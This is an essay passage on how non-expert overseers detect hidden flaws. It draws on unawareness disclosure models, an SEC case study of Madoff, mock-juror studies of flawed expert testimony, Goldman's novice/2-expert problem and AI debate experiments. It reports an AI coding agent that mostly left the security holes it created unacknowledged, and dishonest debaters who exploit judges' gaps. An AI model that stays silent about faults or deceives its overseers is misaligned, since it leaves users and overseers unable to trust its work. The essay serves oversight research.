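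In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper tested this in the laboratory by comparing buyers who had no conception of a second attribute with buyers who knew of it but were uncertain about its value. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the results gave the theory some support.

These models assume a seller who knows the truth. An AI that writes code may resemble such a seller in one way, since training can reward it for approval much as a contract rewards a company. But it may say nothing about a missing row rule because it never considered one. The agent that Deng and colleagues tested usually didn't acknowledge the security holes it left. It could have been hiding them, been careless or not known about them, so even an overseer who knows about row rules can't infer much from its silence.

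### Can general suspicion replace the concept?

People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. The practice owner might tell the software company that she will sign up for only 10 months unless it mentions something important that she hasn't thought of. This works quite well when there is a single unknown attribute. A company with strong protection proves it and gets 30 months, one with fair protection gets 20, and a silent company gets 10. This restores the company's incentive to disclose, even though the owner didn't have the concept in advance.

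The problem arises when she lacks two concepts. Suppose she has never heard of access protection or of records showing who has opened which notes, and the software has strong protection but keeps no such records. The company tells her only about the protection, and she has to decide whether to drop the penalty. If she drops it, the company has gained her trust by disclosing only what makes it look good. If she keeps it because there might always be something else, the company gains nothing by telling her anything, and neither does a competitor that has nothing to hide. To get the incentive right, she would have to know when she has been told about every concept she was missing.

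Competition can help with this. If one company boasts about its access protection, the owner can ask every other company about theirs, and silence then counts against them. The single-seller theory leaves this out. But competition helps only if somebody has a reason to raise the subject. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) describes a situation in which nobody does. A client hires a contractor without knowing the contractor's costs or realising how low costs can be. No contractor tells the client, because the low-cost ones profit from the client's ignorance and the others would look worse by comparison.

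Overseers also have to become suspicious in the first place, and overconfident people, including many investors, may never do so. Those who do often make a request so general that its effect is hard to predict. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the very general request "Review your changes" made no difference. One participant in the medical trial did better by holding back some information and later using it to test the conditions that the chatbot suggested. This check is clever, but it tests an answer against something the person already knows.

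In the four-case example, an overseer who suspects that something is wrong with encrypted products but doesn't know what can't reject B without also rejecting A. If she rejects both, she wrongly rejects A instead of wrongly accepting B. Turning down a good product may lose the practice owner a few hundred pounds and some time, while publishing her patients' notes could ruin her. If A and B are equally common and accepting B does more harm than rejecting A, the overseer should reject both.

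She can also base her suspicion on figures instead of a feeling. Even if she has never heard of a row rule, she can understand that reviewers found access control faults in 64% of a sample of applications written by AI, and that this is a good reason not to put patient notes into hers. But she can't find out from the figure whether her own application has such a fault.

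## How does financial fraud succeed against laypeople and inexperienced examiners?

The missing row rule in the physiotherapy application was probably an accident, but a financial fraudster knows what is wrong with his product and profits until others find out. Fraud cases therefore show how overseers, including professionals whose job was to catch fraud, cope with failures that someone is concealing.

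### A guaranteed 25% a year

In September 2025, pollsters asked 1,004 US adults whether they would put money into an investment that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said they would, 21% definitely and 42% probably. Yet 71% were confident that they could spot a fraud before it cost them money. The educational foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, paid for the survey.

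The offer would turn $10,000 into about $30,500 with no chance of a loss. Anyone who could really do that would borrow from a bank at a much lower rate instead of paying strangers 25%. Someone who knows that high returns come with risk reads "guaranteed" next to "25%" as a warning. People who don't know this find both the return and the guarantee attractive, so a firmer guarantee makes the offer look better to them. The respondents had the relevant words in front of them, much like the physics novices who circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did.

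Investing experience didn't help. Among investors, 72% would definitely or probably have put money in, compared with 52% of non-investors. Of the investors, 75% were confident they could spot fraud.

One hypothetical question is a crude measure, though. The respondents had no money at stake and could not look up the seller. Some may have accepted the guarantee as part of the hypothetical, which would make investing sensible. People who never invest may have declined for that reason alone, which would make them look more alert to fraud than they are. The answers also don't match the losses people reported. Those earning over $100,000 accepted the offer more often than those earning under $50,000 (74% against 58%), but only 10% of them had lost money to fraud in the past year, against 19% of the lower earners. But these losses cover every kind of scam, and many presumably had nothing to do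 with investments.

Reading about fraud made no clear difference either. Of the people who kept up with information about it, 15% had lost money, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Fontes and colleagues suggest that many people start reading only after a loss, which could hide a benefit. Only 12% looked for such information, while 68% read it when they came across it.

Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020) studied financial knowledge itself in *Financial literacy and fraud detection* and found a small benefit. People whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were about three percentage points more likely to detect fraud, while careful money management made almost no difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey, since a person can own shares for years without learning why nobody can guarantee a 25% return.

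### Overcharging without fraud

People can also lose money to a seller who tells them nothing false. Banks sell households structured products, investments whose payout follows a formula, such as 8% a year unless one of three named shares falls by half. Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, analysed about 55,000 such products sold in Europe and found that those with a higher advertised best-case return tended to have more complicated formulas and to earn the banks more.

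A buyer who overpays for one of these products may have only a skill gap, since she can see that there is a formula and could ask somebody what it is worth. If she has never heard that a bank can build its profit into the formula, she also has a concept gap. Either way, checking the bank's statements against outside records would not help her, because the statements are true. A fraudster, by contrast, has to say something false, which records outside his control may contradict.

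### What Madoff said he did

Bernard Madoff was a prominent New York broker who also managed money. Much of it came from feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. He reported steady profits of about 15% a year, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager invents the profits and pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008.

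By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, had received six substantial complaints about him. It had also carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his advisory business, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). Kotz was the SEC's inspector general, and his staff interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails to find out what had gone wrong.

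Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion, which uses options on a share index. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below an agreed level, and a call option pays its owner if the index rises above one. Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together moved much like the S&P 100 index. He said he also bought puts to limit losses, and sold calls to help pay for the puts. Selling the calls meant giving up any gain above their agreed level.

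Suppose the shares cost 100, the put covers losses below 95, the call gives away gains above 105, and the two options have the same price. Leaving out dividends, the client ends up with the following.

| Value of the shares later | Received from the put | Paid out on the call | Client's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 0 | 95 |
| 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 103 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| 120 | 0 | 15 | 105 |

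The client can't lose or gain more than 5. Between 95 and 105, neither option pays anything, so the client gets whatever the shares return. The strategy limits losses but doesn't eliminate them, so it should still lose money in most months when the market falls.

### What an options specialist could work out

Harry Markopolos worked for an investment firm that had sold a product similar to Madoff's. Its marketing department wanted the investment staff to copy Madoff's returns, but they couldn't. Markopolos began warning the SEC in 2000.

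His second submission to the SEC (2001) compares Madoff's reported results with the market over 87 months. The market fell in 26 of them, and Madoff reported a loss in three. In August 1998 the market fell 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. A publicly traded fund that described a similar strategy earned 10.27% a year from 1993 to 1999, compared with Madoff's 15.62%.

Markopolos also calculated whether enough options existed. By Madoff's own description, he needed calls and puts covering as much money as his shares. On 2 May 2000, the Chicago exchange had 102,745 call contracts outstanding on the index. Each contract covered $100 times the index level of 776.75, so together they covered about $8.0 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing at least $3 billion and perhaps more than $7 billion. Madoff would have needed 38% of those calls if he managed $3 billion and 88%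 if he managed $7 billion. Markopolos knew that other traders would have noticed and exploited anyone with a position that large.

Varma, a finance professor, thinks this reasoning about options is correct and says that derivatives courses teach the theory behind it. The modelling took around four hours, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, although Markopolos and his team spent several hundred more hours working out the details of the scheme.

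In 2001, however, Markopolos could work out from his calculations only where the returns did not come from. He told the SEC that Madoff might be incredibly talented or lucky, might be earning real returns in some way he wasn't disclosing, or might be running a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos admitted that he had no hard evidence of fraud. The undisclosed method he had in mind was front-running, in which a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order trades for his own benefit before the order moves the price. This was plausible because Madoff's brokerage handled a great many customer orders. By 2005 Markopolos had a list of about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

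### An examination for the wrong fraud

In May 2003, a hedge fund manager whom SEC staff considered highly credible sent them a complaint about Madoff. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside consultants, lists his concerns. He asked whether the market was big enough for the $8 to 10 billion that Madoff was supposedly trading, and why the returns bore no relation to share prices. He also said that no independent firm held the clients' assets and that the auditor was reportedly related to Madoff. He did not explicitly mention front-running.

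The SEC's examiners did not act on the complaint for more than six months. In December 2003, another SEC division passed on a tip about front-running, and a team in Washington planned an examination focused mainly on front-running. Managers later explained that the team chose this focus because it was what they knew. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* quotes the supervisor as saying it "was the area of expertise for my crew".

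Managers acknowledged that other SEC staff, who examined investment advisers, would have known to check the returns and confirm that the assets existed, but nobody asked them to help. In January 2004 a manager phoned the complainant's firm and discussed, among other things, whether Madoff actually carried out his strategy, but the examination plan did not change.

The choice mattered because examiners looking for front-running assume that the trades happened. They compare the times of the broker's trades with those of his customers' orders and look for trades that came suspiciously early. If the broker has made up the trades, there is no reason for their times to match anybody's orders. The team could have done this examination perfectly, found nothing and been no closer to discovering the fraud.

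Madoff also encouraged the mistake. In the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz says that Madoff tried to steer examiners towards front-running so that they would not get to the real issues. The maker in the earlier example of ten possible faults had to guess which eight the overseer would check, whereas Madoff could influence what his overseers checked by talking to them.

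Senior managers later said that if the team had ruled out front-running, it would probably have gone on to examine the returns and the assets. Supervisors moved the examiners to a project on mutual funds before they got that far, and did not send them back.

### Examiners who did not understand the trades

A team in the SEC's New York office opened a second examination in 2005, unaware of the first until Madoff mentioned it. SEC staff had come across emails at another investment firm whose employees had worked out, step by step, that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. The New York office delayed the start so an examiner who supposedly knew about options could take part. But this examination too dealt only with front-running and cherry-picking (assigning winning trades to favoured accounts and losing trades to others).

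Some of what the examiners missed depends on what happens after a broker buys shares. A clearing house works out who owes what to whom. A few days later (three was standard at the time), the buyer pays and receives the shares, which is called settlement. The National Securities Clearing Corporation cleared nearly all trades between US brokers, and its sister organisation, the Depository Trust Company, recorded how many shares each broker's account held. If Madoff had really bought shares in the United States, the purchases would have left entries in records he didn't control.

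Neither the Washington nor the New York examiners understood how Madoff's trades cleared and settled. The Washington team noticed that the time between his trade and settlement dates varied when it should have been three days, and they couldn't explain why. In New York, a supervisor told the team to confirm how the trades worked. One examiner recalled that Madoff was "somewhat vague" about this, but the team relied on what he told them.

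Madoff had said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, so the New York office asked Barclays for records. Barclays replied that he had recently opened an account, which showed no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate also did business with a Madoff company, but nobody contacted the affiliate. According to Kotz, the official who received the reply decided that it needed no follow-up, and the examiners working under him testified that they never saw the reply.

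One examiner wrote a note asking who was on the other side of Madoff's options contracts, which was close to what had troubled Markopolos. Madoff told him that he had stopped using options in January 2004. This contradicted the emails that had prompted the examination, but the team let the matter drop.

In June 2005 an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running. He wrote that Madoff's timing was excellent and suspected that it came from information about orders in Europe, but he did no analysis to test this. His supervisor later said that the team never found out what explained Madoff's returns.

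### Missing shares

The consultants working for the SEC Office of Inspector General later compared statements that Madoff had sent to his clients with records from outside organisations. Neither team had made this comparison, though the New York team already had those statements in its files. The first row below covers one feeder fund manager's two funds, and the second covers a different feeder fund's holdings in 14 companies.

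| | Madoff's documents for the client | Outside records for his whole firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle shares traded, 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600 | about 136,850 | 12 |
| Shares held in 14 companies, 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 | 396 |

If the trades had been real, the outside figure for Oracle should have been larger than the figure from the statements. The statements covered only one of Madoff's clients, while the outside figure also included his firm's genuine trades for other brokers. But at least 1.5 million of the Oracle shares that this client had supposedly traded that day do not appear in the record.

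The consultants repeated the comparison for 14 companies over four days. In every case, the client's statements showed two to twelve times as much trading as Madoff's whole firm had reported. Madoff eventually told examiners that he had "closer to 15" such clients, so the true discrepancy was even larger.

Madoff said that he traded in Europe before the US market opened, which US records would not show. The consultants found this unlikely, because he would have had to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company in about four hours a day, when very few US shares changed hands. But seeing this problem requires some knowledge of markets, and settling the matter would have required records from European regulators. On some days Madoff also claimed to hold only US Treasury bills, which are harder to trace because many institutions can hold them.

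The consultants therefore conclude that the comparison would have been a major warning sign, and that further inquiry would likely have exposed the fraud. Kotz went further at the Senate hearing and agreed that a single phone call or letter would have been enough. The consultants' version seems more realistic, though they had the advantage of knowing from the start that the trades were fictitious.

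The Washington team nearly made the comparison itself. It drafted a letter, dated 17 December 2003, asking the brokers' regulator (now FINRA) for Madoff's trading data, but never sent it. Team members said the data would have taken too long to go through. Kotz told the senators that the team would have received very little data, because Madoff was hardly trading.

### Was a concept missing?

The SEC's examiners missed Madoff's fraud even though the agency knew what a Ponzi scheme was and several people had given it the right idea in writing. In 1992 it had suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme, and had learned that all of the associate's investments were with Madoff. A manager said that the 2003 complaint contained signs of a Ponzi scheme, and Hedgeweek reports that a senior examiner on the team acknowledged that it could be read that way. The staff who found the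 emails in 2004 thought they suggested that Madoff might not be trading at all. Madoff, who is not a reliable witness, said that a Ponzi scheme "never entered the SEC's mind", according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*.

Much of the failure looks like ordinary bad management. The New York team had no written plan, and both teams lacked the manager who would normally have supervised them day to day. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC put too much emphasis on how many examinations it completed. When examiners wanted to stay longer at Madoff's firm, a supervisor told them their time was up. Another supervisor told the New York team not to contact the feeder funds, apparently fearing a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money.

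The examiners also deferred to Madoff. Junior staff sat with him for hours while he dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to become the next SEC chairman. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then about 15. In 2006 he told investigators his returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for the market. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*, the SEC's staff invariably took him at his word. A person doesn't need specialist concepts to doubt somebody whose story keeps changing. Senator Charles Schumer said at a hearing that a 15-year-old would have known to take some of the steps the SEC didn't.

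Knowledge probably still made a difference, and two SEC offices' reactions to Markopolos offer some evidence. Kotz told the senators that staff in Boston understood Markopolos's complaint and were impressed by it. They sent it to New York, where Madoff was based, and followed up to make sure someone was working on it. The New York investigators were relatively inexperienced and doubted the complaint almost at once. They held it against Markopolos that he had mentioned a reward, although rewards were available only for front-running, which he thought unlikely.

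The investigators also consulted the New York examiners who had recently looked into Madoff. One of them, Lamore (2005), emailed colleagues that Markopolos lacked "the detailed understanding of Madoffs operations that we do". A colleague replied that there was still "a little mystery" about what Madoff did, but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely. The two offices differed in more than knowledge, since New York had just examined Madoff and finding a Ponzi scheme would have meant admitting a mistake. Still, Lamore had spent months on the case, and his confidence resembles that of the survey respondents.

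The investigation that followed dealt mostly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. According to Talking Points Memo, it was one staff member's first real exposure to the business of brokers. The top lawyer on the case later received the highest possible performance rating for her "ability to understand and analyze" its complex issues. The person who rated her was presumably no better able to judge the case than she was.

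If the examiners and investigators lacked a concept, it was probably more specific than the idea of a Ponzi scheme. They don't seem to have known what records real trading leaves elsewhere, so they didn't react when those records were missing. Barclays reported an account with no transactions. In the later investigation, staff asked the brokers' regulator whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps. Someone who knows that a trade worth billions must appear in somebody else's books would probably have been alarmed by these replies. But people who are in a hurry or want to avoid trouble can also ignore an alarming reply, and the evidence doesn't show whether the staff failed to understand the replies or ignored them.

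### Expertise without access, and access without expertise

Markopolos understood options but couldn't obtain the trading records, while the SEC had the opposite problem. Only the SEC, the brokers' regulator, the Nasdaq exchange and the clearing organisations could obtain those records. Even the feeder funds and their auditors had no right to them. Markopolos used his expertise and a great deal of time to make up for this, but he still couldn't prove his case.

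Other outsiders also managed without the records. Knab presents an account by a Geneva investment firm that reached the right conclusion by piecing together public information. Kotz found that many private firms had looked into Madoff and decided not to invest, often because they didn't believe that his strategy could produce such returns or that anyone was trading that many options with him. But expertise wasn't enough if people ignored what they found. Markopolos heard of a London firm that asked to send in outside accountants, learned that only Madoff's brother was allowed to audit the fund, and still invested more than $200 million.

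The SEC could have obtained the records by asking for them, and its staff could have seen that 1,643,600 is more than 136,850 without knowing what a put option is. But they would have needed to know whom to ask. In 1992, the examiners wanted the Depository Trust Company's records but got them from Madoff instead of the company, which let him supply whatever he liked. Staff would also have needed to know what an empty reply meant, or to have instructions explaining it.

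Madoff was apparently more afraid of this simple check than of the experts' arguments. He said he twice thought he was about to be caught. The first time was during an examination at his offices, because he assumed the SEC routinely checked with outside parties. The second was in 2006, when investigators asked for his account number at the Depository Trust Company, but they never used it to verify his trades.

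The failed examinations made things worse for investors. Madoff told hesitant potential clients that the SEC had already examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured them. It was sensible for an investor who knew nothing about options to rely on the regulator, but she had no way of knowing that the examiners had been looking for a different fraud.

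## Do opposing experts help jurors find a flaw they have no concept for?

Jurors get more help than Madoff's investors, who mostly heard one side. When a case depends on science, each side can call an expert, and each side's lawyer can question the other's expert in front of the jury, much as two AI systems would challenge each other in a debate. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, describes how heavily US law relies on this. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, and expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury from any that got through.

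Psychologists have since tested judges, lawyers and jurors, mostly by describing a flawed study to them and seeing whether they think less of it.

### Four versions of one study

In 2009 the psychologists McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave people eligible for jury service an account of a fictional sexual harassment trial. An expert for the plaintiff described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. Each mock juror read one of four versions.

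| Version | How the expert ran the experiment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, at random. A woman who didn't know which then interviewed them. | |
| No control group | All the men saw sexualised advertisements. | They might have behaved the same way without them. |
| Confound | One woman interviewed the men who saw sexualised advertisements, and another interviewed the rest. | Any difference might be due to the interviewer. |
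| Experimenter bias | The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen. | Her expectations might have changed how she treated him. |

The jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower when the control group was missing. They rated neither the confounded nor the biased version reliably lower than the valid one, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth ran a similar experiment in 2010 with 223 people in southern California, this time using a child sexual abuse trial. A defence expert described a study in which 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered either neutral or misleading questions about it. In the confounded version, the neutral questions were all about central details, such as what the medical student did, and the misleading ones were all about peripheral details, such as what the room looked like. Children might remember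 the room less well however they are asked about it. In the biased version, the interviewer knew what results the expert expected. Again, jurors gave reliably lower ratings only when the study had no control group.

McAuliff and Duckworth also checked whether the jurors had taken in the facts. Of those who read the confounded version, 86% knew that only the misled children had answered questions about peripheral details, and of those who read the biased version, 90% knew that the interviewer had been told what to expect. Some will have guessed, since each question had only two answers, but the results were much the same among jurors who answered correctly. Like the physics novices who circled the right words, these jurors had noticed the relevant fact, but they seem to have lacked the idea that it counted against the study.

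This is about as close as the research comes to isolating a concept gap, since the jurors had the information and didn't need to calculate anything. It isn't conclusive, because some jurors may have known about experimenter bias and thought it unimportant in this case. With about 56 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small difference, though it was likely to detect a medium-sized one. The ratings for the confounded and biased versions did not differ reliably from those for the missing control group either, so they may lie in between.

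Jurors noticed the missing control group, which is a little surprising because novices in other fields tend to overlook absences. Perhaps they noticed it because people ask "compared with what?" in everyday life. Even this result isn't entirely dependable, since in an earlier experiment only jurors who enjoy thinking hard rated a study lower for lacking a control group.

### Judges and lawyers

Judges are supposed to catch such flaws before a jury hears the evidence. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked Florida state judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a sexual harassment case, using the same four kinds of version. The last column of the table, from Austin, shows how many judges gave the actual flaw as a reason to exclude the study.

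| Version | Would admit it | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 17% | – |
| No control group | 11% | 8% |
| Confound | 17% | 13% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 9% |

More judges would have admitted the study with experimenter bias than the valid one, though the differences between versions were not statistically reliable. Judges rejected all four versions so often that their decisions would barely show any ability to tell them apart. The small numbers in the last column are more informative. Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than other judges did, and the confounded study lower. But training made no difference to how they rated the study with no control group or the one with experimenter bias, so it seems to have given them only some of the concepts they needed.

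Lawyers did no better with the same materials. Austin reports that 95% of them said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, mostly because they routinely try to exclude evidence that hurts their side. Only about 5% of those who objected did so because of the study's validity, and only half of these named the right flaw. A lawyer can attack a study without knowing what is wrong with it, but the jury won't learn about the flaw from that attack.

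### When a second expert disagrees

An opposing expert should know what to look for. In 2008 Levett and Kovera tested whether such an expert helps jurors, using a written transcript of a child abuse trial. The defence expert's study was either valid or flawed. Some jurors read no opposing expert testimony. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the defence expert's methods or did not address them.

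Jurors who read any opposing testimony gave more guilty verdicts, whether or not the opposing expert discussed the methods of the defence expert's study. The increase was as large when that study was sound as when it was flawed. If the criticism had taught jurors about the flaw, they would have trusted the flawed study less and the valid study about as much as before. Instead, they had become more sceptical of experts in general.

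Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism and tried several improvements, with inconclusive results. Levett and Kovera (2009) got slightly more encouraging results in an experiment using a sexual harassment case. When the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, but their verdicts didn't change.

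*Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) reports a more positive result. In the study, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which a forensic expert overstated what a hair comparison could prove. An opposing expert taught jurors about the limits of the method and led to more acquittals, while instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. But the first expert's testimony was invalid in every version of the case, so jurors who had only become suspicious of all experts would also have acquitted more often.

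### What cross-examination taught

Austin and Kovera (2015) had a lawyer question the expert instead. Undergraduates heard an expert on eyewitness testimony describe a study that either had or lacked a control group. The lawyer either asked detailed questions about the study's methods or attacked the expert's credentials. Students who heard the detailed questions rated the study as more valid when it had a control group.

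Austin gives two accounts of the other students that are not quite consistent. In one, students who heard the attack on credentials gave both studies equally high ratings. In the other, students rated the flawed study lower even without the detailed questions, and the questions only widened the difference. If the second account is right, the lawyer strengthened an idea the students already had instead of giving them a new one.

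Cross-examination has done worse with less familiar flaws. In her own later experiment, Austin showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about an intelligence test. The test could be unreliable, giving inconsistent scores, or open to experimenter bias. Questions designed to expose these flaws didn't help jurors recognise either one, even when they came from the judge. An earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues had a similar result for poor construct validity, where a study doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

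Jurors can respond when a lawyer questions a witness about his own bias. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, ran a simulated trial with jurors at a county courthouse. A forensic dentist lost credibility when a lawyer brought out that his conclusions were subjective and that he had seen information that might have biased him. Most people already know that someone who has heard the rest of the story may see what he expects.

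### Naming a flaw and explaining it

Several differences between the experiments could explain why detailed questioning worked in 2015 when an opposing expert had failed in 2008. The 2008 jurors were members of the public, while the 2015 jurors were undergraduates, some of whom may have studied research methods. In 2008 jurors had to decide between two experts who contradicted each other. In 2015 the only expert had to answer questions about his own study, so jurors didn't need to take a rival's word. The questioning was also unusually thorough.

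The last difference may matter most when jurors lack a concept. A critic who only names a flaw might say that the interviewer in the children's study knew what results to expect, but nine in ten jurors had already understood that. To explain the flaw, the critic would have to add that an interviewer who expects misled children to make mistakes may unintentionally sound doubtful when she questions them or record an unclear answer as an error. The difference between the groups might therefore come from her and not from the questions.

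*Making Science Clear in Court* (Association for Psychological Science), Kovera's review of the research, mentions one arrangement in which an opposing expert did help, by using a visual demonstration to lead jurors through the flaws and show how they undermined the conclusion. This fits the idea that explaining a flaw works better than naming it. But none of these experiments compared the two while keeping everything else the same, and Austin's failure with experimenter bias suggests that a few minutes of explanation may not be enough.

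Definitions alone don't seem to be enough either. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave participants a glossary of research terms and let them continue only once they had answered questions about it correctly. The participants then read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that favoured the suspect. Laypeople trusted studies of about 1,000 people more than studies of about 10 (65 against 54 out of 100 in one experiment). But although they had just shown that they knew what the terms meant, they did not trust replications, which repeat earlier studies, or meta-analyses, which combine many studies, any more than single new studies. People with doctorates did, by five to seven points.

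These features also had no clear effect on how guilty either group thought the suspect was. Similarly, an overseer could learn to spot weak evidence and still make the same decision about whether to accept the AI's work.

### How much mock juries can tell us

The mock jurors read summaries or watched short recordings, and their answers had no legal consequences. Most never discussed the case with anyone. A jury of twelve might include someone who knows what a confound is and can explain it to the rest, though McAuliff and Duckworth cite research suggesting that jurors seldom discuss expert testimony when they deliberate. *Individual versus group decision making*, which did study groups, acknowledges that mock juries never fully represent real ones but notes that controlled experiments on real juries are hard to run.

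Kovera and her collaborators also ran a large share of these experiments, typically with psychological evidence, so more results from other laboratories and other sciences would be useful. Written summaries probably make the task easier in one respect, since a juror can reread the description of a study but can't replay a witness's testimony.

The experiments also make the jurors' task easier by having the expert openly describe the flawed procedure. A dishonest expert would leave out that the interviewer knew what to expect, so jurors would lack the information as well as the concept they need to spot the flaw.

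### Choosing whom to believe

A juror who can't judge a study might still be able to judge the people arguing about it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts is more credible, without any opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to use.

He distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to the experts' field and the novice can't check, from exoteric ones, which she can. She may not understand an esoteric statement, or she may understand it but be unable to tell whether it is true. The practice owner wouldn't understand "there is no row-level rule". She would understand "patients can read each other's notes", but it would look false from her own screen.

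Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are more reliable than others if one of the two experts is trying to deceive the novice.

The experts' arguments are probably the weakest evidence the novice has. Since she can't check most of the premises, Goldman suggests that she watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warns that a well-coached witness can also look good by this standard. A deceptive expert only needs to have a reply ready, because the novice can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

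Agreement among experts helps only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert would approve 80% of safe applications and 40% of unsafe ones, and the practice owner starts out thinking her application is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. One approval raises the probability that it is safe to 67%. A second approval from an equally good expert who judges separately raises it to 80%. But if the second expert just repeats the first, the probability stays at 67%, no matter how many more experts do the same.

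Goldman shows that this is true even if the second expert only sometimes follows the first. Call the experts X and Y. Y's approval adds something only if

P(Y approves | X approves, application safe) > P(Y approves | X approves, application unsafe).

Y must be better than chance at noticing when X is wrong. The SEC's examiners largely failed to meet this condition when they relied on what Madoff told them, so their apparent approval added little evidence beyond his own word.

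Credentials mostly show that someone is competent, and a competent liar can have them too, as Madoff's standing in the industry demonstrated. Ratings by other experts are more useful if those experts have checked the person's work independently.

A novice can often find evidence about an expert's interests, which bears directly on the expert's honesty. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. That is a good reason to be careful with company-funded studies, but it doesn't reveal which of them are wrong or what is wrong with them. Evidence about interests also doesn't help much when both sides have something to gain, which is common in court. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when every expert may be biased, or when they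 can't tell which experts are.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because statements that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognize this without learning astronomy.

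Track records remain fairly reliable when an expert is deceptive, provided that the novice or someone independent observes the results. Madoff could show steady profits because he wrote the record himself. The record must also cover the kind of fault in question. An application without a row rule could log patients in correctly for years, but that record wouldn't reveal the missing rule. Jurors also can't leave the courtroom to look up how often a witness has been right.

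An honest opposing expert can sometimes make a claim checkable without waiting for a track record. He could log in as one test patient while the practice owner watches, then open another test patient's notes. The other expert could still insist that the login takes care of security, but the owner could see whose notes were on the screen.

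## What have AI debate experiments with non-expert judges shown?

In most experiments on AI debate, the judge could tell who was right if she could read a certain text, but only the debaters have read it. This makes the answers easy to mark, but it also means that the experiments test an information gap, which one well-chosen quotation can close. Jurors who hear two experts disagree have a different problem, because they usually know what a study did and have to work out whether it was sound.

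### Debates about a hidden story

Parrish and colleagues (2022) ran early debate experiments with people as both debaters and judges. The judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, taken from the QuALITY dataset. In one experiment each debater had a single turn to argue for an answer, and in another each had two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

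Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debaters argue at greater length. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and used science fiction stories from the same collection. The judge saw a question and two answers, one of them right. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In an average debate, judges saw only 3.5% of the story.

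Missing evidence explains much of the difference. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater has a strong incentive to quote that evidence, and a judge who reads it will usually understand it, because the stories are in ordinary English. Quoting the code of the physiotherapy application would help its owner much less, since she can't read code.

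Even with an information gap, judges sometimes overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. This happened in 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, though that is only about nine debates. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a limited kind of expertise gap, and that larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning might give different results.

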